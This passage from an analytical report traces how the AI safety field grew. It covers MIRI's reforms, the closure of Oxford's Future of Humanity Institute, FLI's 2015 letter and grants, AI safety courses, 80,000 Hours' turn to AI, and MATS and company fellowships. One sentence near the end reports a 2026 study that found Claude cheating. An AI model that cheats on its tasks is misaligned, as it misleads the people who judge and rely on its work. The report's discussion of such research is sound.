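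| Staff believed they were unusually rational, without good evidence | They probably were, but had often overestimated it | Helped start a separate centre for rationality training |
| Staff spent their time on blogging and training instead of research | It had to find supporters before it could hire mathematicians | Expected more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |
| Someone stole $118,803, over a fifth of a year's budget | It told donors, knowing they might punish it | Fewer bank accounts, with three or four people checking them |

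Most of these changes began before the critique appeared. Muehlhauser's list started in September 2011, when he joined the staff, although Karnofsky had raised some of the same complaints with the institute earlier that year.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had never been able to run the institute, and said that generous funding had kept it alive until it found someone who could. Muehlhauser didn't think money had been the obstacle. He wrote that a donor database, a strategic plan and basic bookkeeping were all in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Muehlhauser's explanation is more convincing, because many of the repairs cost almost nothing. One reader worried that if the institute had ignored standard advice about running a charity, it might also be ignoring basic points when it disagreed with mainstream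 AI researchers.

The institute then narrowed its work. It sold the Summit and the "Singularity" name to Singularity University, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In October that year its leaders told Open Philanthropy (2013) about workshops for technical researchers and a plan to write up open problems in Friendly AI, which gave mathematicians something to work on. Open Philanthropy, by then under Karnofsky, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research.

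### An institute inside Oxford

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had been writing about existential risk since 2001. In 2005 James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology, gave the university more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for three years.

Bostrom and three researchers produced 40 journal papers and five books in less than two years, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Much of this work was done to satisfy funders. The European Union paid for one of the first big projects, on the ethics of improving human abilities. Even new appointments had to satisfy outside academics, who wanted candidates whose work they could recognise.

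FHI gradually made AI risk a respectable subject by treating it as one academic topic among several. Yudkowsky spoke at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. He circulated a draft at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of DeepMind gave a talk. In 2013 Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, gave the keynote at another conference that FHI hosted. Oxford University Press published the book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Experts had therefore seen the argument three years before the public did, whereas Drexler had taken his to the public first.

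Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Campos and Schiff note that it drew largely on ideas that people at MIRI and FHI had developed. Readers who had ignored those ideas on LessWrong took them seriously in the book, partly because Bostrom was an Oxford professor, but also because he argued more carefully than most of the blog posts had and AI had improved a lot by 2014. The previous edition of Russell's textbook had already discussed Yudkowsky's work.

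Many AI researchers still doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, so FHI's staff began publishing at AI conferences. In 2016, for example, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind showed how to interrupt certain learning systems without teaching them to avoid interruption, using mathematics that sceptics could check whatever they thought about superintelligence.

Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second gift was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. FHI grew to about 40 staff, started a two-year programme for young researchers and housed the group that became GovAI. Its researchers gave evidence to the British parliament, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

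### How FHI closed

FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, although by the end most of its staff were not philosophers. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money. Its senior researchers gradually left, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. GovAI left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

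In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" for its closure. Sandberg, who worked there almost from the start, describes a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. His colleagues invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which was the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

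*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, is the fullest independent account. Ough interviewed many former staff, and he also heard that FHI had been difficult to deal with. Staff travelled without the required risk assessments. They bought a guest a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter telling Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty and made matters worse, as did an attempt to have Open Philanthropy ask the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy.

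Oxford has explained very little. It said publicly that it had closed FHI after considering how best to organise its research, and it acknowledged the institute's contribution. When Ough sent detailed questions, Oxford replied with the same statement. The faculty's chair declined to comment. The record therefore comes mostly from one side, and Ough's magazine receives money from FHI's largest funder. The criticism from Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cotton-Barratt is particularly useful because both had worked hard for FHI and had no obvious reason to defend the faculty.

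The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed because it had too little goodwill from its faculty, not because of the forgotten SIM card. A faculty that valued the institute would have tolerated much worse. Philosophers judge one another by papers in prestigious journals, but FHI wanted ideas that would change what people did about the future. Nick Bostrom, its director, spent little time persuading the faculty that this work was worth the trouble.

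### Puerto Rico, the letter and the grants

FLI was less than a year old when it held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had founded it with Tallinn and others. They invited AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers, and people who had worried about superintelligence for years, including FHI's staff. They kept journalists out and didn't let guests repeat what others had said without permission, so a professor could admit to being worried, or call the whole subject nonsense, without being quoted in a newspaper.

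About a week later FLI published an open letter. It described the benefits that AI might bring, including an end to disease and poverty, and called for research to make AI systems reliable as well as powerful. The letter's main demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It referred readers to a longer list of research priorities by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI, which covered economics and law and sorted the technical problems into four kinds:

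- **Verification:** how to prove that a system meets its specification.
- **Validity:** how to make sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't behave badly anyway.
- **Security:** how to stop attackers from manipulating it.
- **Control:** how people can correct it once it is running.

The list applied these headings first to systems that existed or soon would, such as self-driving cars, and then to systems more capable than people. More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter, among them Hassabis, Russell and the president of the main professional society for AI researchers.

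Within days Musk gave FLI $10 million to pay for such research. Almost 300 teams applied. In July 2015 FLI announced 37 grants worth about $7 million in total, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The winners included projects to help AI systems learn what people want by watching them, to make systems explain their decisions, and to keep weapons under human control. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total. The average grant, roughly $190,000, was enough for a computer scientist who already had a laboratory to put a student on the problem, though not enough to build a new one. The Singularity Institute had struggled to get established scientists to join it, and the grants avoided this problem by funding scientists where they already worked.

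FLI held a second meeting in January 2017, at Asilomar in California. The organisers collected proposed principles from existing reports, and the participants revised them. FLI kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. These covered research, ethics and long-term issues. One is that AI developers should cooperate so that competition doesn't lead them to neglect safety. Another is that people must plan for catastrophic and existential risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact.

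The principles did not require anyone to act, and the 90% rule favoured wording that few people could object to. Still, the principles mentioned existential risk, which the 2015 letter had not, and well over a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed them in 2017.

### Why researchers signed

The 2015 letter was easy for researchers to sign. A specialist in software verification could sign it and continue the same work, with a new reason to ask for funding. The Singularity Institute had a harder task, because it asked people to accept a chain of claims about an AI that nobody knew how to build, and then to donate to the institute. Foresight had the same difficulty with chemists.

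Signatories also did not have to agree about superintelligence. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, signed the letter and remained a prominent sceptic about AI wiping out humanity. The letter also presented AI researchers as people who would solve the problem, while earlier warnings had often made them sound like its cause. Because of the private meeting, many of the first signatories already knew that respected colleagues would sign too.

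The timing helped as well. AI systems had begun to recognise images and play video games impressively, and *Superintelligence* had come out six months before. A similar letter in 2005 would probably have attracted far fewer signatures. But the 2015 letter's calm wording seems to have mattered too, because few researchers would have signed the warning about killer machines that the press often made it out to be.

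A signature from someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy is weak evidence about extinction risk, and advocates who cite it as support are exaggerating. The letter was good for getting research started but would have been almost useless for getting a company to stop anything. Open letters since 2023 have asked for much more.

### University or independence

A new subject benefits from a university's reputation. FHI used Oxford's reputation to attract academics to its conferences and get a hearing from officials, and it could recruit doctoral students. An independent institute has to earn all this slowly, and the Singularity Institute mostly failed to. But the university also controls the payroll. During the pandemic, an FHI researcher found a donor to fund the expansion of his COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world. The work required outside software engineers, and accepting the grant through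 Oxford proved too difficult, so the expansion never happened.

Because the Singularity Institute was independent, it could pay Yudkowsky to write essays for years, which no philosophy department would have done. Many of the people who later worked on AI safety came to the field through those essays. The institute could also make Muehlhauser executive director two months after hiring him as a researcher. A university's finance office is slower, partly because it checks where the money goes. Before the theft, nobody outside the institute had the authority to insist on proper accounts.

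FLI got much of the benefit of both independence and university affiliation. Because it was independent, it could organise a meeting and spend Musk's money quickly, and it gave most of that money to researchers whose universities' reputations lent the work credibility. This works for a funder, but an organisation that wants to employ its own researchers has a harder choice. Its best option is probably to do as GovAI did, starting inside a university while the subject is little known and leaving once funders and officials know the group.

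Some groups never need to leave their university; Georgetown University still houses the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A founder who wants to stay should settle who can approve hires, grants and outside contracts before the first gift arrives, while the university still has a reason to be flexible. Someone senior then has to maintain the relationship with the department, even if they would rather do research. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020, when FHI still had most of its people and could have moved them elsewhere.

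## Teaching newcomers: paid seminars, free courses and career advice

Most people who become interested in advanced AI don't know how to do research, unlike the professors who won FLI's grants in 2015, and many aren't yet sure what there is to worry about. They need teachers, who have to be paid. Singularity University, which had bought the Singularity Institute's name and yearly Summit, came to rely on fees from executives, while BlueDot Impact teaches for free and relies on donors. Newcomers also arrive through student groups and 80,000 Hours, which decided in 2025 to concentrate on advanced AI.

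### Singularity University

Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which Kurzweil announced in February 2009. They named it after a predicted moment when machines improve themselves too fast for people to follow. According to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, about 40 students would live on a NASA campus in Silicon Valley for the first summer and study fast-moving technologies and how to use them against problems such as disease and poverty. The summer programme lasted ten weeks, and Google, Nokia and other companies sponsored the university. The founders aimed to improve the lives of a billion people within a decade.

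The university had no permanent professors. Hagel and Brown (2013), in *When the professor works at Google*, thought this might be the future of higher education. Part-time staff ran 12 subjects and brought in 160 guest lecturers a year, about 40% of them new each time. In some subjects, up to 85% of the curriculum changed every year. This kept the teaching current but made mistakes hard to notice. If a lecturer's five-year prediction turned out to be wrong, both the lecturer and the lecture could be gone by then, and nobody would have to explain the error.

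Singularity University began as a nonprofit. Between 2012 and 2013 it converted to a benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. It also sold shorter courses and private events to companies.

Nikola Danaylov, who runs a blog and podcast about the singularity, attacked this arrangement at a meetup the university had organised in the Netherlands. *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Danaylov, 2015) described the business model as "Create scarcity to sell abundance". The university had hundreds of recorded lectures, but he had heard from several people that some faculty were afraid to publish them in case nobody then paid to attend. MIT and Stanford were already putting courses online for free. He also said the university charged up to half a million dollars for a private event and took 5% of the companies it helped to start, which gave it little reason to back a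 project like Wikipedia that would never make money.

Danaylov admitted that he had a personal reason to be disappointed, since he had once hoped to write for the university's website and never heard back. Rob Nail, the university's chief executive, phoned him and said, without specifying which, that some of his points were good and some were bad.

Danaylov's best point was about the university's goal of reaching a billion people by its tenth year. If its reach doubled every year, as its own theory of exponential growth would suggest, it would have to reach 125 million people by the seventh year, and he thought it was nowhere near that. The goal was also too vague to check. For example, the car-sharing service Getaround came out of the university, and it's unclear whether everyone who has rented a car through it should count.

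### The Google grant and the allegations

In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Singularity University had lost its grant of $1.5 million a year from Google. The magazine also reported allegations of serious misconduct and faculty complaints about the focus on profit. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*, citing a later Bloomberg story, lists the allegations as sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination.

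The company answered within two days. Nail (2018), in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, said that Google had only reduced its funding for the summer programme, and still supported another of the company's projects. He gave this order of events:

1. The company decided to postpone the summer programme and redesign it.
2. This left 14 staff without work, and the company dismissed them.
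3. Google cut its funding some months after the decision to postpone.

Nail said that many of the allegations concerned the earlier nonprofit and people who had since left. He added that the company did not tolerate discrimination or impropriety, and that outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices compliant.

Nail may well be right about the order of events, but if so, the company chose to suspend its summer programme while it still had Google's grant. His answer to the allegations was weaker, because even an audit that finds proper employment procedures cannot establish whether a teacher assaulted a student.

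Nail left in November 2019, and the company cut more staff. Now called Singularity, it sells a five-day Executive Program in Mountain View, California, for $15,900, excluding travel and accommodation. The next one runs from 25 to 29 October 2026 and has room for 120 people. A full program at list price brings in $1.9 million, more than Google used to give in a year, so the company has little financial reason to spend ten weeks teaching people who can't pay.

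The customers also affect what the company teaches. Executives come to learn what will happen to their industry and how to respond. Singularity tells them as fact that humanity "is on track to experience 20,000 years of technological progress" in the next century. In June 2026 its South African partner turned the executive programme into a year-long course about adopting AI. Participants work on company strategy, internal rules for using AI, and plans for putting it into operation, according to Bizcommunity's *Singularity relaunches Executive Programme for a new era of leadership*. This is reasonable training for managers, but it assumes that their companies should adopt AI, and a company paying for the course has little interest in hearing that some AI systems should perhaps not exist yet.

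### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. It became an organisation in 2022 and ran its first AI safety course for 400 people. Its *About us* page reports 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 by 2026. It raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, and has now raised $71 million in total. It moved from Cambridge to London and then to San Francisco, and it plans to grow to 50 staff within a year.

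That is about $7,000 raised per person trained, though the cost of a place must be much lower, since the money also pays for grants and future growth.

Most participants start with a course on where advanced AI is heading and what people could do about it. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a common name for advanced AI) describes the course to applicants. They need no technical background, and BlueDot says it cares less about their CVs than about what they will do next. It advises people who doubt that they are the right sort of person to apply anyway. Applicants say when they are free, and the organisers try to match them with a group that meets at those times.

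BlueDot's course is free and takes 25 hours, spread over five weeks or, for participants who can take a week off work, done in five days. In the five-week version, participants spend three hours a week reading and writing, then two hours on a video call with about eight others and a facilitator, whom BlueDot describes as an AI safety expert. Participants get a certificate at the end.

The writing matters because agreeing with an essay about AI is easier than writing down which danger seems worst and why, then defending that answer to eight people who have read the same essay. BlueDot wants participants to finish with a view on which threats matter, some early ideas about solutions and a next step.

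For most people the next step is a specialised course in technical AI safety, governance or biosecurity, and some then do a project. BlueDot runs a Technical AI Safety Projects Sprint, in which a participant might test a model for dangerous behaviour or repeat a published safety experiment. The participant has to rent computing power or pay for access to a commercial model.

BlueDot Impact started a small grants programme largely to pay computing bills. In the programme's first few months, it made 77 grants totalling just over $50,000, or about $650 each. Applicants had to show work already under way, a specific cost that was holding it up, and a reason to think the work mattered. BlueDot aimed to decide in about five working days. Some of the grants it came to value most paid for something other than computing, so it widened the programme to cover events and other projects. It also approached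 a few people who hadn't applied and suggested that they do so.

The grants have since become much larger. BlueDot Impact now gives up to $20,000 for a quick project, and between $20,000 and $200,000 to someone who wants to leave a job to work on AI safety, start an organisation or report on the subject. The lawyer could therefore take a free course in January, do a project in the spring and get a BlueDot grant to leave her job at the hospital by the summer. This support is generous, but one organisation may then introduce her to the problem, judge her first project and fund her change of career. If BlueDot misjudges which work is useful, she may not hear that from anyone else until after she has resigned.

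### What a free course depends on

BlueDot's courses are free, so a teacher in Nairobi can join the same discussion as a consultant in London. BlueDot has no reason to hide its reading list and doesn't have to please participants' employers. It could also grow from 400 people to more than 10,000 in about four years without having to find that many paying customers.

BlueDot does have to please its donors, who mostly want more people working on AI safety. It therefore advertises that 25% of its graduates take what it calls impactful roles within six months. If the lawyer reads carefully, argues well and decides that the danger is exaggerated, she has done everything a good teacher could ask, but in BlueDot's figures she looks the same as someone who stopped paying attention. A university would have less trouble with this, because it only needs her to understand the arguments.

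BlueDot also depends on other organisations to hire and supervise the people it trains. Its career grants can support people while they wait for a job, but only for a limited time.

### Student groups

Student groups usually use the same model as BlueDot, with a small group, a weekly reading and a discussion leader. Most of the groups that lead people towards AI safety focus either on AI safety itself, like those Kairos supports, or on effective altruism more widely. They are cheap because students run them in their spare time and universities often lend them rooms.

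The effective altruism group at the University of Chicago runs an introductory course that it calls a fellowship, although it is not a paid placement. At the end of the course, the organisers asked everyone to apply for a free one-to-one careers conversation with 80,000 Hours. A former organiser said that few applicants got one, but that the chance of getting one was a strong attraction and that the application exercises were useful in themselves.

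The organisers of another student group made career conversations compulsory and ran them themselves. Newcomers first have an informal chat with a mentor. They later fill in a planning sheet, which the organisers adapted from one by 80,000 Hours, and discuss it with a mentor for up to an hour. The group doesn't need an outside adviser, but the mentor may be only two years older than the student and may never have had a full-time job.

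The main weakness of student groups is that their organisers graduate. An excellent group can disappear the following year, and whoever restarts it has to find readings and rooms again. BlueDot avoided this problem by hiring staff.

### 80,000 Hours changes course

80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of working hours in a career, gives away written guides, a podcast and a job board, and advises some applicants individually. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. But until 2025 it also produced new material on subjects such as factory farming and nuclear war, so a student who cared most about animals could use it too.

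In March 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on AI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that its staff thought companies might plausibly build advanced AI within a few years, before governments had settled the rules for it, and that too few people were working on the risks. The charity kept its old articles online but largely stopped writing new ones on other problems, unless AI made those problems worse. It still listed jobs in other areas, but only the more promising ones. Its advisers already favoured people interested in AI, so their work changed less.

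Many readers of the EA Forum objected. One commenter, who worked on AI full time, pointed out that reducing existential risk isn't the top priority of most effective altruists. In a survey, about 30% of them said they wouldn't have joined the movement if it hadn't focused on the cause they cared about most. By covering only AI, the charity might lose people who would have come to AI later. A staff member accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped the urgency would attract older people, whom the charity had mostly failed to reach. She also thought some careers do so much more good than others that a smaller audience might still achieve more.

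Another commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to start a separate organisation for AI and leave the existing one unchanged. The charity had spent thirteen years earning trust and a high place in search results, which nobody could quickly replace. 80,000 Hours had considered a second website, but it said that a new organisation would take too much time when the problem was urgent. It also wanted to use its existing staff and audience. This is a good answer from the charity's point of view, since its established name was the most valuable thing it had to offer AI safety, but it doesn't help people who wanted advice about other problems, such as malaria.

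The student organisers had a more practical complaint. The Chicago group had presented 80,000 Hours to its members as a source of advice on every kind of effective altruist career. Its organisers had felt uneasy about this even before the announcement, and now they expected to stop sending people there. Another commenter said that sending a student to an adviser who would always recommend AI was like "a bait and switch". Someone else answered that the old arrangement had been worse, because 80,000 Hours had held strong views while appearing open. That seems right, since the announcement told students what kind of advice they would get, and they could look for another adviser if they didn't want it. The staff suggested that groups offer several advice services, including Probably Good, which covers many causes.

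Some readers cared more about how the charity had decided. *80000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community*, by a newcomer to the movement, called the change potentially justified but objected that the charity had neither been open enough nor asked the community for its views. Another commenter, untanglerfish, wanted it to promise to return to its broader work if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if AI models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said only that it would look for signs that the strategy was failing, and that it would need a fairly strong reason to change.

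This last suggestion looks better now than it did in 2025. In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours said that advanced AI by 2030 was plausible. Early in 2026, it changed this to "within the next decade" and explained that it now thought the years from 2030 to 2035 more likely than the years before. It kept the same strategy, which is defensible because a student who changes direction in 2026 will be more useful in 2033 than in 2028. But if both an early date and a later one support the same strategy, readers can reasonably ask what date would change it, and 80,000 Hours could answer them by publishing a threshold.

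### Choosing a design

Anyone planning a course has to decide what to charge, whom to admit, how long to run it, where to hold it and how to teach a subject on which experts disagree. An organiser who looks for mistakes in these decisions can spot most kinds early.

| Choice | How it can fail | How an organiser would notice |
|---|---|---|
| High fee | Teachers avoid conclusions that would annoy the people paying | When money is short, the free places go first |
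| No fee | People enrol without meaning to finish | Groups shrink after the first session |
| Strict selection | Organisers choose people like themselves | Rejected applicants later do as well as accepted ones |
| Open admission | Facilitators spend their time on basics | The best-informed participants leave first |
| A few days | Participants leave excited but have learned little | Feedback is excellent, but a month later few can explain the main argument |
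| Many weeks | People with jobs and children drop out | Most of those who finish are students |
| Online | Participants never become colleagues | Members of a group don't contact each other afterwards |
| In person | People who can't travel stay away | Most participants come from a few cities |
| One side of a dispute | Participants repeat the teacher's opinion | Nobody can name a serious critic |

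The price of a course mostly depends on who benefits. A company will pay $15,900 for a manager to learn how AI might change its market, but not for a course that persuades an engineer to leave for a charity. The engineer may also hesitate to pay for a course that leads to a career with a probably lower salary. So a course that aims to move people into AI safety will usually need donors. A small deposit, returned to everyone who finishes, might discourage casual applicants without keeping out many serious ones.

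Fees also limit who applies. Singularity has an admissions committee and says it turns some applicants away, but the price has already excluded most people who might have applied. BlueDot looks for applicants with drive and a readiness to act. This is sensible if the aim is to fill jobs, but people who are ready to act on a danger usually believe in it already, so the groups may contain few sceptics.

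BlueDot says that its five-day and five-week courses "end in the same place". This may be too optimistic, because five weeks gives participants time to think an argument over, discuss it with a sceptical friend, and come back with a better question. Mic Mann, who helps to run Singularity's South African partner, says that short courses create awareness but not real understanding, though he was selling a longer course at the time. BlueDot is unusually well placed to test whether the extra time helps, because both versions have the same content. It could randomly assign people who are free for either one, and compare what they can explain three months later.

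The choice between online and in-person teaching is easier, because an organisation can start online and teach in person later. BlueDot teaches beginners online, where adding another group costs little, and keeps its in-person programmes for people who have already decided to work on AI safety. Singularity flies everyone to California at the start, which makes more sense for customers who are partly paying to meet each other.

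The hardest choice is how to teach a disputed subject. BlueDot promises that its course will examine the evidence on how fast AI is progressing, and both good and bad outcomes. But it advertises the course to people who already think that AI companies have no serious plan. Under the heading "What leaders are saying", it quotes four people, including the heads of Anthropic and Google, and all four describe advanced AI as near, dangerous or both. It could easily have also quoted a sceptic such as Yann LeCun.

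The course discussions may be much more balanced than the advertisement. An organiser can check by asking participants, in the last session, to write the best case against the course's main claim, and then asking an outside sceptic whether he recognises his own view in the answers.

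## Training researchers through mentorship

People who finish a course like BlueDot's can usually explain why advanced AI might be dangerous, but few have done any research. Learning to do research takes practice under someone who can judge which experiments are worth running. Doctoral students get this practice over several years, while AI safety fellowships try to provide it in a few months. MATS, which started in 2021, is the best-documented of these fellowships.

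### How MATS works

MATS needs mentors before it can admit fellows, because the mentors decide the research topics. One or more mentors with a shared research agenda form what MATS calls a stream. Mentors come from AI companies, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and research nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026. The summer 2026 programme, the largest so far, had 100 mentors for 120 fellows.

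The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows work full time, mostly in Berkeley, California, with a smaller group in London. How they get a project depends on the stream. In one, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch ideas at an opening session. Fellows spend about a week trying some of these, then submit their preferences. From the second week, most report to the researcher who pitched their project. A cybersecurity stream assigns the topic and lets fellows decide how to approach it.

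MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. That isn't much for someone who has never run a research project, so MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week. The managers help fellows who are stuck, track progress and assist with grant applications. A competent manager can notice that a fellow has been fixing the same bug for two weeks, which leaves mentors, who are scarce, more time for questions only an expert can answer, such as whether an experiment is worth running.

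Fellows write a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium. About two weeks after the programme ends, those who did well can start a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS says it has recently accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for one. Ten weeks is a short time to produce a research paper, so for many fellows the main programme is partly a trial for the extension.

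In 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three. For the first autumn cohort, from 28 September to 4 December, it offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, as well as housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing come to about $30,000 per fellow over ten weeks, so a cohort of 120 would cost about $3.6 million, excluding housing, meals, travel and staff. Computing costs more than the stipend, so a founder with less money could save a lot by choosing mentors whose research needs little of it.

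### Choosing 120 fellows from 2,200 applicants

The most detailed account of how MATS selects people is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a collection of 31 statistical analyses on an unsigned website. It draws on applications and mentors' ratings from five cohorts, data that an outsider would have struggled to get. But MATS does not appear to have acknowledged the collection, so the figures that follow are unconfirmed.

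Applicants used to apply to mentors one by one. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes answering questions from 13 mentors, getting interviews with three of them, and then accepting an offer from a different mentor whose questions the applicant had not had time to answer. Summer 2026 was the first cohort with a fully central review, which had three stages:

1. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
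2. A language model scored the remaining applications, and about 600 of the highest-scoring applicants went forward.
3. Those applicants chose streams, and the mentors ranked the people they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

About one applicant in eighteen got an offer. MATS uses a language model for the first read of applications, and bans applicants from using one to write them unless a particular form allows it.

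Most applicants chose the empirical track, which is for experiments on AI systems. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the scoring formula for that track:

*Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills*

*Technical skills = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics*

MATS scores applicants from 0 to 4. It first multiplies the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's research is directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it is distant. A biologist who scores 4 for research, 2.5 for technical skills and 3 for soft skills would have the research score cut to 2.4, giving an overall score of 2.5. An AI researcher who scores only 3 for research, with the same other scores, would get 2.8 overall. MATS says it wants talented people whom other programmes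 overlook, but this multiplier makes them harder to find.

The scores predicted mentors' choices moderately well. Suppose you pick one applicant whom a mentor ranked and another whom nobody ranked. In *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That figure flatters the formula, because mentors rarely saw people with low scores and so could not choose them. Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the figure was 68%. (That is more than 600 because MATS also let some people through by other routes.)

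The formula was more useful for finding weak applicants than for ordering strong ones. Mentors ranked about 8% of the applicants who reached them from the bottom three-fifths of scores and 29% of those from the top fifth, so they still turned down most of the highest scorers.

*C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares what MATS knew about applicants with the ratings that mentors later gave them. It could do this only for earlier cohorts, because nobody had yet rated the summer 2026 fellows' work when it appeared. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. The accompanying text gives "under 25%", but two of those figures are higher. Each cohort had fewer than 70 fellows with complete data, and a model fitted to so few people usually predicts their ratings better than it would predict those of new fellows.

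A coding test did worse, predicting who got in but showing almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* recommends against scoring applicants on it. This may be too hasty, because someone who got in despite a poor coding score probably had another strength, such as an excellent paper. Comparing only the people who got in would hide much of the test's value. The same problem affects the finding that MATS's overall score did not predict results on a separate test designed by Anthropic, since the 87 people who took that test had already passed the earlier stages.

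Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, while MATS began to centralise its review. Mentors may grade each cohort against the last, so this doesn't prove that quality stayed the same. But a new programme should probably spend little on elaborate scoring of applicants. It could reject the clearly unsuitable, let mentors choose from the rest, and accept that some of the people they turn down would have done just as well.

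### Other programmes

Many applicants aren't ready for MATS, and other programmes prepare them for it. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, an EA Forum post, arranges these programmes in a grid with three levels, by how prepared a newcomer should be. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped to fill in the grid, and according to the post, people could argue with any of the placements.

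ML4Good, on the first level, runs short residential bootcamps for people new to the field. ARENA, on the second, teaches the engineering needed for experiments on language models. Both teach set material, so they can admit more people without finding a senior researcher for each one, but participants may leave without having chosen their own research question.

SPAR and AI Safety Camp are also on the second level, and give people a first research project. SPAR, which Kairos runs, matches them with mentors for part-time online work. AI Safety Camp forms online teams, each around a project leader. People can keep their jobs or stay at university while they find out whether they like research, and the organisers don't have to house them. But participants have to fit the project around their other commitments, and a team that meets only on video calls can easily break up.

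Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes a programme like MATS with a smaller budget. Fellows work full time for nine weeks and receive a total of £6,000 to £8,000, plus help with accommodation and travel and at least £2,500 for computing. Most write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. About 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions.

### Fellowships run by AI companies

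Anthropic and OpenAI now train newcomers themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* describes a four-month programme in which Anthropic's researchers mentor fellows, and says more than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers or other public technical work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI's fellows must each produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset, by February 2027.

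| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $8,000 a month |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | £6,000–£8,000 in total, plus help with accommodation and travel | At least £2,500 in total |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in the United States | About $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | Credits for OpenAI's models and other support |

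Anthropic's pay is equivalent to $200,000 a year, more than three times MATS's stipend. An independent programme that can't match it will lose some applicants. AI companies can also offer mentors who know what goes wrong in the newest models and may be able to get a good fix adopted.

OpenAI gives its fellows no access to its internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mostly use open-source models and public services. Both groups could do much of the same research at MATS, and they can't check what their company says about a model it hasn't released.

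A company that supplies the mentors also decides which research questions they will supervise. A fellow who wanted to investigate whether Anthropic should train its next model would probably struggle to find a supervisor there. Fellows who hope for a job also have a reason to avoid embarrassing their hosts. Even so, an Anthropic fellow was first author of a 2026 study that reported cheating by Claude.

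Some company fellowships are not mainly about safety. Anthropic's main programme has tracks in reinforcement learning and in making AI systems run faster, alongside those in safety and security. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes two more fellowships, which pay $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. Scientists, philosophers and others will build tests and datasets to help Claude reason better in their subjects, and work by an earlier group already informs its training. This is mostly capabilities work, although a model that reasons better about policy might also give safer advice. Because such different programmes are all called fellowships, applicants would do well to check what they will be building.

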